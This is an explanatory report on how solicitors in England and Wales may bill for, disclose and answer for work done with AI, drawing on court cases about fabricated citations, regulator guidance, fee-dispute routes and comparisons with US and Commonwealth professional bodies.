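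Competition will protect large companies better than individuals. Lloyds uses standardised pitch documents to compare firms' prices, and Morgan Stanley can run a tender. Someone going through a divorce may hire a solicitor once in their life and not know how long a financial statement should take. They can compare fixed quotes more easily than hourly rates, provided the quotes cover the same work.

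In some litigation, the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs at a tariff set by court rules. Hogan says these fixed recoverable costs now apply to money claims of up to £100,000. The tariff does not fall when the winner's solicitor uses AI, so the loser gets none of the saving. The fee agreement between the winning client and their solicitor determines which of them benefits. Hogan expects the biggest gains to go to firms that specialise in large numbers of similar claims and design their work around automation.

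Part of the saving may also have to go towards training. Clients have long helped fund junior lawyers' training by paying for their routine work, and the panel in London accepted that AI makes it harder for juniors to gain experience. Sarma suggested more secondments, in which a firm lends a young lawyer to a client to learn about its business, but someone still has to pay the junior's salary during the secondment. If clients refuse to pay £500 an hour for beginners, firms will have to pay for their training out of profits or recover the cost by charging more for senior lawyers.

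## Responsibility for AI-assisted work and for choosing not to use AI

A client who consents to the use of AI accepts certain risks to their information, but does not agree to careless work. If a solicitor reviews a supply contract with an AI tool and misses a clause that lets the supplier double its prices, the solicitor is responsible for the mistake, even if the client agreed to the use of AI in the client care letter.

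The SRA points out that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it. Relying on an AI tool's output would not excuse false citations in a court document. A term in which the client accepts that AI makes mistakes would give a firm little protection against a consumer, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 does not let a business exclude liability for failing to use reasonable care and skill.

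A firm also cannot count on recovering its losses from the AI company. The news report *AI liability clarified* says that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, considers that developers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for harm from uses they could not foresee. Invented court cases are easy to foresee, so this principle might not protect a developer in every dispute, but the developer's contract may limit what it has to pay.

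The High Court applied the same principle where a client had done the AI research himself, in one of the two cases decided in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin). Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He looked for cases using public AI tools and other sources, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. Al-Haroun took the blame and tried to clear his solicitor, but the court said his errors "do not absolve his legal representatives of responsibility" and referred the solicitor to the SRA.

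### Matching the checks to the risk

Rose reports that the Law Society's advice to match human involvement to risk applies to running the firm as well as to legal work. For example, if an internal program that checks whether the firm already acts for an opponent misses a match, the firm may have to stop acting for both clients.

Rafael Patron, an Italian AI specialist, suggests in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) that lawyers sort tasks by the consequences of an error, whichever tool they use. A supervisor can read a covering letter like a junior's draft and check it against the file. A research note that decides whether a client sues needs much closer attention. Most document reviews and research summaries fall in between.

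Automation bias, or deferring too readily to automated output, makes checking harder than it sounds. The Law Society suggests reading AI output as sceptically as a trainee's work, which is a good minimum, but the comparison has limits. Patron describes a partner who receives an AI-assisted note on the deadline for bringing a claim. The note cites six real cases correctly, so the partner signs it off, but it could still apply the wrong legal test or overlook a fact that changes the answer. An AI draft tends to read as finished, without the hedged sentences or thin paragraphs that usually show where a junior is unsure. The partner could guard against this by working out a provisional answer before reading the note's conclusion.

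AI agents need more care because they can take several steps before anyone checks their work. If an agent misreads a renewal date and writes to the landlord, a solicitor who later finds the error cannot take the letter back. It is therefore sensible to check the work before anything leaves the firm. The Law Society also advises firms to record a generative tool's inputs, outputs and errors if the tool does not do so automatically. Those records would help the solicitor trace the error.

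Because checking is normally chargeable, a firm that bills by the hour does not lose money by checking carefully. The risk of the task also limits what the firm can charge. A firm can easily justify 2.5 hours checking the review of a major supply contract, but the same time on a covering letter would not be "properly" spent. A short note explaining why the firm chose a particular level of checking can therefore help it justify both the work and the bill.

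### What happened when nobody checked

Frederick Ayinde was challenging Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness application. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, drafted a document that cited five non-existent cases and misstated the Housing Act. The council's solicitor wrote that nobody could find the cases. Haringey Law Centre, which represented Ayinde, asked Forey for copies several times but never received them. It then sent the council a reply, drafted by Forey, that called the errors "cosmetic" and declined to explain them.

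Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each in wasted costs, and asked for both to be referred to their regulators. Two senior judges then considered whether Forey was in contempt of court. She denied using AI but could not show where the cases had come from. The judges thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision, but warned that this was not a precedent.

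No court has found that AI produced the five cases. For solicitors, the more useful part of the judgment concerns Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge at the law centre. He had not drafted the document and at first had no reason to suspect it. The judges referred him to the SRA because he responded inadequately after the council warned him, and because they had doubts about how he had satisfied himself that Forey was competent. They cleared the paralegal who worked under him.

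The June 2025 judgment describes free chatbots as incapable of reliable legal research. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but the duty to check research against authoritative sources does not depend on how often a tool is wrong. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

In *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), a small claim about the return of goods, the cases cited seem to have been real but did not support the arguments. Sabrena Rodney's solicitors, AML Legal, filed three documents for her appeal. These cited one case twice under the wrong reference, and it supported neither of the two points it was cited for. A list of authorities included the comment "your client was a litigant in person", which looked like a chatbot's advice to a lawyer. A paralegal had prepared the list with tools that included the research assistant in the firm's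 practice management software. The solicitor responsible, Mahmood Hussain, read the list but did not check the cases.

Judge Grimshaw accepted that Hussain was remorseful and had not set out to mislead anyone. A person is in contempt only if they know the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true, and negligence is not enough. The judge therefore did not start contempt proceedings. But on 23 April 2026 he referred Hussain, the firm and its director to the SRA, and ordered that the judgment be published. He said that "even the most simple of checks" would have revealed the errors. Looking up the four problem cases in the National Archives' free database might have taken half an hour, which is £150 of chargeable time at £300 an hour.

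A specialist tool that protects confidentiality can still get the law wrong. Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases* describes an earlier claim against a university in which a solicitor said the research function built into his firm's legal software had generated two fake cases. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026) describes how a junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons, a large firm, used AI to research insolvency law and received the text of a rule that did not exist. The judge called a hearing over misleading statements in the firm's letters to the court.

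Patron cites a count, reported in October 2026, of 81 UK court cases and 2,149 worldwide with confirmed or suspected AI fabrications. Both figures are probably too low. They also exclude advice that cites real cases but reaches the wrong conclusion, which is much harder to notice.

### Whether avoiding AI can be negligent

The Taskforce disagrees that avoiding AI altogether is safest, though a solicitor might draw that conclusion from these cases. Its July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Henderson Chambers' *Lucy McCormick Co-Authors UKJT Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) dates it to 7 July and notes that it was launched at the Law Society. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

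Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* quotes the test a court would apply, which is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in that context. The court would look at any rules or guidance from professional bodies and at expert evidence of what competent professionals do.

The Taskforce gives the example of a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial cases, who fails to advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. The solicitor's mistake is not giving the advice, which the client is free to reject. If a case involves 60,000 documents and a junior lawyer can read 50 an hour, a review by hand takes 1,200 hours and, at £150 an hour, costs £180,000. A client who only later hears that a tool could have removed half the documents from the review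 has an obvious complaint.

Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the Taskforce's two other examples: a radiologist who does not use an extremely effective, reasonably priced system for detecting tumours, and an auditor who does not use AI to check more transactions than people could ever review. AI has a large advantage in all three examples. The law firm also stresses that the standard of reasonable care changes as tools become common, and that a client can claim only for foreseeable loss caused by the professional's failure.

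For now, a solicitor who reads a ten-page lease without AI faces little risk of being found negligent for that choice. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the *Bolam* test still applies to doctors. Under that test, a professional is generally not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have acted in the same way. Courts use a similar approach for solicitors, and many responsible solicitors still read short leases themselves.

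The Law Society states in the practice note that neither it nor the SRA has guidance on when solicitors should use AI, and that "none is planned at this time". It also knows of no existing or planned duty to use the technology. This makes a negligence claim for not using AI harder, since the Taskforce's test depends partly on professional guidance. However, the Law Society accepts that a court could decide for itself what a reasonable solicitor would have done. As more firms use AI to review documents, experts will find it easier to tell a court that a competent solicitor would at least have mentioned it.

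A client can also use a contract to create a duty that the general law does not impose. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that a contract may specify which AI system to use or a level of accuracy to reach. A bank that wants a share of the savings from AI could require the use of AI in its contract with a law firm.

### Costs beyond the purchase price

Jonathan Goldsmith, a member of the Law Society's board, objected to the Taskforce's statement in a Law Gazette article written in a personal capacity. He called the guidance "marvellous" but criticised it for counting only the purchase price of an AI system, and not the electricity and water that data centres use, harm to mental health, or dependence on American and Chinese technology that a foreign supplier could one day switch off. He also argued that AI is taking work from junior lawyers, so there will soon be no senior lawyers with the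 skills to supervise it.

The point about junior lawyers is the hardest for the Taskforce to dismiss, because its own approach relies on competent human oversight. A solicitor who has never reviewed a supply contract by hand will be worse at noticing what an AI review has missed. The environmental impact is real too, but solicitors can sometimes reduce it without refusing to use AI altogether. The Law Society's *Answering your questions* suggests using a smaller model where it is good enough, or an ordinary search engine.

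Goldsmith illustrates the resources AI consumes with the radiologist's system, a difficult example for his argument because few patients would accept a missed tumour to save electricity. He asks more broadly whether a solicitor may lawfully refuse to use AI because it harms the public interest. Where the SRA Principles conflict, those that protect the wider public interest take precedence over a client's interests, but the SRA's examples are matters such as the rule of law and public confidence in the profession, and water use would be hard to include. Today, a solicitor who objects to AI can probably still refuse to use it, provided clients know this and understand the effect on price before they hire the firm.

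### A client who refuses AI and then objects to the bill

Sometimes the client decides against using AI. Suppose the owner of a small factory tells her solicitor not to use it on the supply contract. The solicitor reviews the contract by hand in ten hours and bills £3,000. The owner then learns that the review would have cost about £1,050 with AI, and refuses to pay the £1,950 difference.

The billing rule favours the solicitor, because the solicitor actually worked the ten hours and the client's instruction not to use AI made them necessary. The strength of her complaint depends on what the solicitor told her when she refused. An email would have been enough: "You have asked us not to use AI on this contract. Reviewing it by hand will cost about £3,000 instead of about £1,050. Please confirm that you would like us to go ahead." If she confirmed, her complaint is weak.

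If the solicitor said only that the work "may cost more", the client has a better case, because solicitors must give clients the best possible information about cost and the price almost tripled. Her case is stronger still if she refused AI because she thought every AI tool trained on its users' documents, and the solicitor knew the firm's tool did not but never corrected her. She would still have to show that she would have agreed to AI if she had known the facts. An earlier message saying she would not allow it at any price would make that difficult.

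The solicitor also cannot keep the bill down by using AI without telling the client. That would break the client's instruction, and a bill that described the work as a manual review would mislead her.

### Telling the client and telling the court

A firm that tells its client it used AI does not always have to tell the court. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council recommended different rules for lawyers, witnesses and experts. Lawyers would not have to declare that AI helped with documents such as skeleton arguments (written summaries of a party's case), as long as each document names the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for it. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts would have to explain their use of AI in enough detail for the court and the other side to test their evidence.

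| Use of AI | Telling the client | Telling the court, if the recommendations become rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting a skeleton argument in a secure system | Yes | No, if a named lawyer takes responsibility |
| Rewriting a witness's account | Yes | The witness could not truthfully sign the declaration |
| Analysing data for an expert report | Yes, if the firm knows about it | Yes, with enough detail to test the evidence |

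The difference comes from each document's purpose. A judge can test a lawyer's argument against the law, and the lawyer is responsible for it whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. A witness statement is useful because it contains what the witness remembers. The law firm CMS points out that court rules already say trial witness statements should be in the witness's own words.

A client's consent therefore cannot make every use of AI acceptable. A solicitor who asks a secure tool to shorten a witness statement may have done everything the Law Society expects, but if the tool turns "I think the van was white" into "the van was white", it has changed the evidence. The Council is concerned about such changes rather than the use of the tool itself. In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), it took the view that uses such as transcription and spell-checking need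 no declaration.

The proposal for lawyers works only if the person named on a document is the one who checked it. In *Rodney*, the skeleton argument carried the name of the firm's director, who said she had not drafted or reviewed it. She and Hussain blamed the firm's software for inserting her name, but the judge struggled to understand that explanation.

According to Legal Futures, the Council wants the committee that writes the civil court rules to draft a practice direction, which would also cover the penalties for misusing AI. The Council asked the legal regulators to consider joint guidance and training, and called for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers. None of this is binding until the committee acts, but individual judges can act sooner. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that one judge has already given experts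 an instruction in line with the recommendation.

Solicitors should ask experts about their use of AI before sending them any papers. If a medical expert put a client's hospital records into a consumer chatbot, even full disclosure in the report would not undo the harm to the client's confidentiality.

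## How a client or the regulator can act on a breach

A client whose solicitor breaks the rules on AI can complain, go to court or report the firm, and the best route depends on what went wrong. For example, a solicitor might paste a client's draft witness statement into a personal ChatGPT account that allows its chats to be used for training, without asking the client. Another firm might use AI to review a supply contract in 3.5 hours but bill for ten, so its client pays £3,000 instead of £1,050.

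The table lists the main routes. The main source for the rules on complaints, the Legal Ombudsman and assessment (a court's review of a bill) is the Civil Justice Council's *Reform of the Solicitors Act 1974, Part III* (2026), a consultation paper on disputes over solicitors' fees.

| Route | Who may use it | Time limit | What they must show | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint to the firm | Any client | The firm has eight weeks to deal with it | Nothing formal | Apology, refund or other agreed remedy |
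| Legal Ombudsman | Individuals, very small businesses and some other small bodies | Six months from the firm's written response, and normally a year from the event or its discovery | That a remedy would be fair and reasonable | Up to £50,000 in compensation; a limit on fees, with no cap |
| Assessment | Any client who receives a bill | One month as of right; later only if the court allows it | That the charges are not fair and reasonable | A lower bill |
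| Court claim | Whoever was owed the duty | Usually six years | Breach of a duty and, for substantial damages, a loss | Damages or an injunction |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | People whose personal data is involved | Normally three months from the last meaningful contact with the firm | Breach of data protection law | Reprimand, order or fine |
| SRA | Anyone | No fixed limit | Breach of the SRA's rules | Rebuke, fine, conditions or referral to a tribunal |

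### The witness statement in the chatbot

The client should first ask the firm what the solicitor uploaded, when, and to which account. Before deleting the chat, the firm should save a copy as evidence. But many firms handle complaints badly. *Lawyers Covered* (2026), the law firm RPC's update on professional risks, reports that a quarter of consumers in the Ombudsman's latest annual data had received no response from their lawyer.

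The Ombudsman does not have to decide a complaint as a court would, so it could award compensation for careless handling of the statement without deciding whether the upload waived privilege. The award would probably be modest unless the client had lost money. A client who accepts the Ombudsman's final decision can no longer sue over the same matter, so someone with a potentially large claim should get advice before accepting.

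To sue for breach of confidence, the client has to show that the information was confidential, that the solicitor had a duty to keep it confidential, and that the solicitor used or disclosed it without permission. If the solicitor uploaded a client's statement to a personal ChatGPT account, all three look fairly easy to prove, but loss is harder. If nobody read the statement, damages may be small, although a court could order the solicitor to delete it and not to do it again. If a court later made the client hand the statement to the opponent because the upload had destroyed privilege, the loss could be much larger, and the client could also sue for negligence.

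Anyone the statement identifies can complain to the ICO, including a neighbour or a former colleague who has never met the solicitor. A company cannot complain about its own trade secrets, because data protection law covers only living people. The ICO does not award compensation, so anyone seeking it has to agree it with the firm or sue. The firm has to report a personal data breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

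The SRA is likely to take the upload seriously. RPC notes that the warning notice treats the Upper Tribunal's remarks about ChatGPT as good law and does not mention that some commentators disagree with them. A solicitor under investigation would therefore be unwise to rely on the argument that a chatbot is not "the public domain". The confidentiality rule applies whether or not the upload destroyed privilege.

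### The bill for hours AI saved

A complaint to the firm may be enough, because a refund of £1,950 would cost it far less than a disciplinary investigation. If it is not, the client may be unable to use the Ombudsman. A factory with 40 employees, for example, is too large to qualify. The Ombudsman also says it handles complaints about service, not about price alone, though the Civil Justice Council finds this hard to reconcile with a 2013 High Court decision. An eligible client can get around this restriction by also complaining about poor costs information, for example that the firm never revised its £3,000 estimate after deciding to use AI.

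Assessment is the more obvious route, and it works best for time-based fees. A costs judge decides what is fair and reasonable from factors such as the complexity of the work, the skill it required and the time the firm spent. A written fee agreement can prevent an assessment, but not where the client has agreed to an hourly rate and disputes the hours. A client with a fixed fee under such an agreement must first persuade the court that the agreement is unfair or unreasonable.

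The deadlines for an assessment are strict. After the first month, the court can choose whether to allow one. After 12 months, or once the client has paid, the client normally needs "special circumstances". If the client paid more than 12 months ago, the court has no power to order an assessment. A client who pays promptly and learns two years later that the solicitor used AI can therefore no longer get one.

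Such a client might still sue for deceit. The six-year time limit for that claim runs from when the client discovered the fraud or could reasonably have discovered it. But the client would have to prove that someone at the firm knew the time entry was false or did not care whether it was true, which is much harder than showing that ten hours was too many.

An assessment can also cost the client more than it saves. If the judge cuts the bill by at least a fifth, the solicitor normally pays the costs of the assessment. Otherwise, the client normally does. Cutting £3,000 to £1,050 is a 65% reduction, but a client who can only show that one hour was excessive saves £300 and may have to pay for the whole assessment. Solicitors Journal's *Perrett v Wolferstans* describes a 2026 case in which a costs judge reduced a firm's charges for its own work from £4,800 to about £3,864 but left a success fee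 of £1,775.85 unchanged. The two sums together fell by about 14%.

The SRA can discipline the firm but will not assess the bill. It can fine most solicitors and firms up to £25,000 itself, and it refers the most serious cases to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which can strike a solicitor off the roll. If dishonesty has caused a loss that the client cannot recover elsewhere, the SRA's Compensation Fund may pay, but RPC explains that payment is discretionary.

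### What the client can find out

These routes help only a client who suspects something. The bill for the supply contract may list "reviewing agreement, 10 hours", which looks normal because the job used to take ten hours. An upload to a chatbot doesn't appear on a bill. In the Upper Tribunal case, the judges learned of the adviser's uploads because they were questioning him about a false citation.

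The firm holds most of the evidence:

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it | How the client might get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time entries | Who recorded the hours, when, and any later changes | The firm | By request, or in an assessment |
| AI tool logs | When a lawyer uploaded a document and what the tool produced | The firm or its supplier | By request, or by court order |
| Drafts and version history | When the lawyer worked on the document and what they changed | The firm | Partly from the client's file; otherwise by request or court order |
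| Chats in a personal account | What the solicitor pasted in | The solicitor and the AI company | By request to the firm, or by court order |

These records are most useful together. If the log shows that the solicitor uploaded the contract at 10:00, and the version history shows the last edit at 13:30 the same day, an entry of ten hours looks false. The records do not prove this, because the solicitor might have read a paper copy that evening. An honest firm can also use the same records to defend itself if its lawyer needed eight hours because the tool misread the pricing schedules.

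A client has no general right to everything on the firm's computers. Finished advice and letters written on the client's behalf usually belong to the client, while internal emails and time records usually belong to the firm. Section 68 of the Solicitors Act lets the High Court order a solicitor to hand over papers, but in *Hanley v JC & A Solicitors* (2018) the court held that this power does not cover documents the solicitor owns. Individuals can also ask for a copy of their personal data, which the firm must normally provide within a month. The copy should include much of what a solicitor pasted into a chatbot about them, if the firm still has it, but may include little about how long a lawyer spent reading a contract.

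An assessment gives the client more, because the solicitor has to provide a breakdown of the bill, the client lists the items in dispute, and the judge can ask to see the file. But Exall's *Assessment of costs*, a barrister's running collection of rulings, notes a Court of Appeal decision of September 2026 that a former client could not use formal written questions to find out whether their solicitors had received commission on an insurance policy. The case was not about time records, but a client will probably do better asking for the tool log for one document on one day than asking how the firm uses AI.

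A client who suspects a breach should promptly ask the firm in writing to preserve its AI chats and logs, before disputing the bill. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, and a firm may not keep its own logs for long.

The SRA's Code partly makes up for this by requiring solicitors to be open with clients when things go wrong. A solicitor who realises they have pasted a witness statement into the wrong tool should therefore tell the client without waiting for a complaint. The duty does little to help a client whose solicitor has deliberately inflated a time sheet.

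### What the SRA has done so far

The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The reports are allegations, not findings. The issues under investigation include inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. The SRA has not named billing as one of them, and no published disciplinary decision appears to concern hours saved by AI.

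That is weak evidence that firms bill correctly. The SRA says some reports came from senior judges and others from solicitors reporting themselves. Nobody outside the firm can check a time entry the way an opponent or a judge can check a citation in a public database.

Ignoring the SRA's warning notice creates a disciplinary risk for managers and supervisors as well as for the person who used the AI. Managers share responsibility for their firm's compliance, and supervisors remain accountable for the work they supervise. If a paralegal pastes client documents into a chatbot because the firm has no policy on AI, the SRA could investigate the partners as well.

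*Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports the clearest outcome since the notice, though the case did not concern client data or billing. In September, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer. He was already before the tribunal over a criminal conviction for employing a client who had no right to work in the UK. He used AI to draft his defence, which contained wrong quotations and citations. When the SRA's barrister pointed out the errors, he admitted using AI, but he had also used it to draft the reply containing that admission, which included more false material.

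This was the tribunal's first case on AI hallucinations, and the tribunal said it would have struck Kumar off for either matter alone. He argued that he lacked the expertise to check the output, and that the *Ayinde* judgment did not directly apply to him because he was not a solicitor, but the tribunal rejected this. The decision suggests that the tribunal will punish AI misuse severely when someone repeats it after a warning, but a single careless upload by a solicitor who admits it is a very different case.

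### Whether a court has cut a bill because of AI

No court in England and Wales appears to have reduced a bill because a lawyer used AI or could have used it. The summaries in Exall's collection up to 30 November 2026 include no such ruling, though not every costs decision is published. In the Patents Court case mentioned earlier, the judge refused to cut a budget on that basis.

Courts have made lawyers pay for AI mistakes. Legal Futures' *Law firm that cited fake AI-generated cases to pay wasted costs* describes an order against a firm that cited two fictitious cases. Such an order covers the cost of the work the mistake caused, but it does not refund charges for hours that AI saved.

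A costs judge would disallow the 6.5 hours that nobody worked on the ten-hour bill, whatever the reason, so the client does not need a precedent about AI. A client would find it harder to argue that a lawyer who did work ten hours should have used AI. The closest support may be a June 2026 decision described in Solicitor News' *Court disallows £30,000 success fee in ongoing costs dispute involving Fletchers*. The judge disallowed a success fee of more than £30,000 because the client would probably have used his existing legal expenses insurance if the firm had made proper enquiries. By analogy, a client could argue that they would have chosen a £1,050 review if the firm had mentioned it. The argument would be weaker where the firm had no suitable tool, or where the client had refused AI.

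### Proposed changes to bill disputes

In April 2026 the Civil Justice Council proposed replacing the rules for challenging solicitors' bills. All charges would have to be objectively "fair and reasonable", and a single time limit would give clients one year from receiving a bill to challenge it, whether or not they had paid. The court could extend the limit where that was fair and reasonable.

Individuals and small organisations would complain to the firm and then to the Ombudsman if the costs of a matter were under about £50,000. The Ombudsman's power to handle complaints about price alone would be made clear. These clients could go to court afterwards only with permission and a good reason. Larger clients, and clients with larger bills, would have to try mediation or another form of dispute resolution before going to court.

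The proposed time limit would help clients who discover hidden AI use late. Someone who paid the £3,000 at once and saw the tool log six months later would still be in time, whereas under the current rules they need special circumstances. They would have to act quickly, because the year would also have to cover the firm's eight weeks and the Ombudsman's investigation.

The Council would also stop clients from challenging a fee agreement for lack of "informed consent". Conduct rules and consumer law would deal with poor explanations instead. The proposal covers consent to fees, not to the use of client data. A client who had agreed to a separate AI charge without understanding it could still argue that the amount was unreasonable. The Council expects agreed terms to justify the charges in many court cases, but suggests an exception for hourly billing where there is evidence of inefficiency.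 That exception could help clients argue that a firm should have used AI.

The Law Society supported reform in its response of 26 June 2026 but said there was too little data to judge whether these proposals were necessary or workable. Its vice president, Brett Dixon, told the Law Gazette that the Ombudsman had been "battling a backlog of cases for years". Solicitors Journal's *Reforms to solicitors’ costs must be evidence-based* reports that the Law Society doubts the Ombudsman has enough specialist expertise, which would matter in a dispute that depended on tool logs and version histories. Complaints to the Ombudsman rose by 37% in 2025/26, and the Council accepts that its plan will not work without more funding.

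The Legal Services Consumer Panel, which represents users of legal services, objected for a different reason. According to RPC, it wants unfair fee agreements to be unenforceable, whereas the Council would only reduce the charge to a reasonable amount. Under the Council's approach, a firm caught billing ten hours for 3.5 hours' work would still collect its £1,050, so the civil rules alone would do little to deter overbilling.

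The consultation closed on 16 July 2026. The final report is due in 2027, according to the Civil Justice Council's *Solicitors Act* page, and the main changes would then need an Act of Parliament. Until then, the one-month and 12-month limits still apply.

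## How other legal professions answer the same two questions

The professional bodies that have addressed hourly billing largely agree that a lawyer may charge only for time actually worked. They differ more on fixed fees and on when a client must consent to the use of AI. The table covers the main American opinions, the two bodies for barristers in England and Wales, and five law societies elsewhere.

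| Body | Date | Force | Client consent | Charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Bar Association (ABA) | July 2024 | Persuasive only | Required before client information goes into a tool that learns from it | Actual time; an unchanged flat fee may be unreasonable |
| Florida Bar | January 2024 | Advisory | Recommended before a third-party tool receives confidential information | No improper billing, such as charging twice |
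| Supreme Court of Virginia | November 2025 | Probably binding in Virginia | Not covered | Actual time; an unchanged flat fee is not automatically unreasonable |
| Bar Council | January 2024, reviewed November 2025 | Does not bind the regulator | No specific rule | Not covered |
| Bar Standards Board | May 2026 | Regulator's guidance on binding rules | No specific rule; tell the client if AI materially affects the service | Not covered |
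| Law Society of Scotland | Undated | Guidance on binding rules | Consider it where AI does part of the work; no client information in public tools | Fair and reasonable; tell the client if AI materially affects the cost |
| Law Society of Ireland | Undated | Creates no new rules | No general duty even to disclose, unless asked | Not covered |
| Law Society of New South Wales | January 2026 | Guidance | The client should know and approve | Time-based bills should reflect time saved; all fees fair, reasonable and proportionate |
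| Queensland Law Society | Undated | No statutory effect | Tell the client where feasible | Actual time; fixed fees must be fair and reasonable |
| Law Society of British Columbia | October 2023 | Guidance | Seek it if confidential details cannot be removed | Fair and reasonable, with no answer specific to AI |

### Consent in the United States

Each American state has its own conduct rules for lawyers, most of them based on the ABA's Model Rules. The ABA's ethics committee explains the Model Rules in formal opinions. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, a law firm's commentary, points out that these opinions are persuasive but not binding, and that state bars and courts may disagree.

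Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, was the ABA's first on generative AI. Its consent rule is based on the duty of confidentiality and concerns "self-learning" tools, which use what lawyers type in to improve later answers. Such a tool could reveal one client's information to another user, so the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering any information relating to the case. The rule applies even to a tool that only one firm uses, because the tool could pass information to colleagues who should not see it. A firm that wanted to train a model on 20,000 closed files would therefore struggle to argue that it didn't need consent because the model stayed on its own computers.

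The lawyer has to explain why they want to use the tool, how it would help the client, what kinds of information it would receive and how others might use that information against the client. A general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. This sounds stricter than the Law Society's remark about client care letters, but the practical difference may be small, since a clause specific enough to count as informed consent in England could probably satisfy the ABA too.

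The opinion does not generally require consent if the tool keeps inputs confidential and does not learn from them. But separate rules on communication may still require the lawyer to discuss the use of AI with the client. The lawyer must answer truthfully if the client asks about it, and should raise it unprompted if the output will influence an important decision, such as whether to settle a lawsuit whose outcome the lawyer has used AI to predict.

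States have adopted versions of this position. Florida's Opinion 24-1 came six months before the ABA's. It recommends informed consent if using a third party's tool would disclose confidential information, whether or not the tool learns from it. According to the legal research trainers Internet For Lawyers, it also tells lawyers to verify AI's work and avoid improper billing. Florida's wording could cover an ordinary business account with training switched off, if giving information to the provider counts as disclosure. English lawyers have the same argument about paragraph 6.3.

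North Carolina added a different reason for consent in a 2024 ethics opinion. Its lawyers need not tell clients about AI they use for ordinary tasks such as legal research. But if a lawyer hands substantive work to an AI tool, the state treats this like outsourcing to a nonlawyer, which requires the client's informed consent in advance. Consent could therefore be required even if the tool is perfectly secure.

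### Flat fees in the United States

Opinion 512 allows a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool to charge for that time and for the time reviewing the draft. The supply contract from the earlier sections took 3.5 hours with AI instead of ten, so an American lawyer charging by the hour could bill 3.5 hours for it, as a solicitor could.

The ABA is more specific than the Law Society about charging for time spent learning a tool. Lawyers may not charge a client for learning a tool that they will use regularly for other clients. If the client asks for a particular tool that the lawyer does not know, the lawyer may charge for learning it, but should agree this with the client first, preferably in writing. That exception seems fair. A bank that insists on its own document system, for example, is asking for something the lawyer would not otherwise have bought or studied.

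The disagreement is about flat fees, the American term for fixed fees. The ABA says it may be unreasonable for a lawyer to charge the same flat fee as before if AI makes the work much faster. A firm that had charged £3,000 to review a supply contract would have to reconsider that price once AI cut the work to 3.5 hours.

The Supreme Court of Virginia approved a different approach on 24 November 2025, with immediate effect. Its *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025) also limits hourly fees to time actually spent, but holds that charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is "not per se unreasonable". Course materials from the law firm Allen & Allen (2019) describe an earlier Virginia opinion on fees, approved by the same court, as having the effect of law. Opinion 1901 presumably has that status too, which would give it more force in Virginia than the ABA's opinion has anywhere.

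The ABA and Virginia opinions apply nearly the same rule. A fee must be reasonable, and the lawyer considers eight factors, including the time and labour required, the skill needed, the usual local price, the results and the lawyer's experience. The ABA gives considerable weight to the fall in labour. Virginia says that time should not be the "preeminent or determinative factor", and gives three reasons.

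The first is that AI can increase the skill a job requires, because the lawyer has to know when to use the tool, how to instruct it and how to spot its mistakes. This argument is convincing for a heavily negotiated patent licence but much less so for a standard tenancy agreement, which needs little checking. The opinion lists routine documents among the tasks where AI can save the most time, so the argument is weakest for some of the work where the question matters most.

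Virginia's second argument is that clients pay for results. A review that finds the clause letting the supplier double its prices is worth as much to the factory owner if it takes 3.5 hours as if it takes ten. That is true, but the value of a result has never been the only limit on a lawyer's fee. For example, a will may decide who inherits a £2 million estate, but few people would accept a bill in proportion to that sum.

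The third argument is that the market will bring prices down. The opinion accepts that the going rate may drop as lawyers become more efficient, but says the conduct rules should not make lawyers give up the benefit while clients still receive value. The usual local price is one of the eight factors used to judge whether a fee is reasonable, so a lower going rate would limit what lawyers can charge under Virginia's approach. Once most firms review such contracts for £1,500, a lawyer who still charges £3,000 will find it harder to justify the fee as reasonable, but clients don't have this protection until prices have fallen.

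Virginia also requires lawyers to explain the basis of their fees adequately. According to the opinion, this could be particularly important when a tool has saved the lawyer a lot of time, because the lawyer may need to explain why their experience and technical skill still justify the price. A Virginia lawyer who kept the £3,000 fee might therefore have to tell the client that the work now takes much less time, and the client could then try to negotiate.

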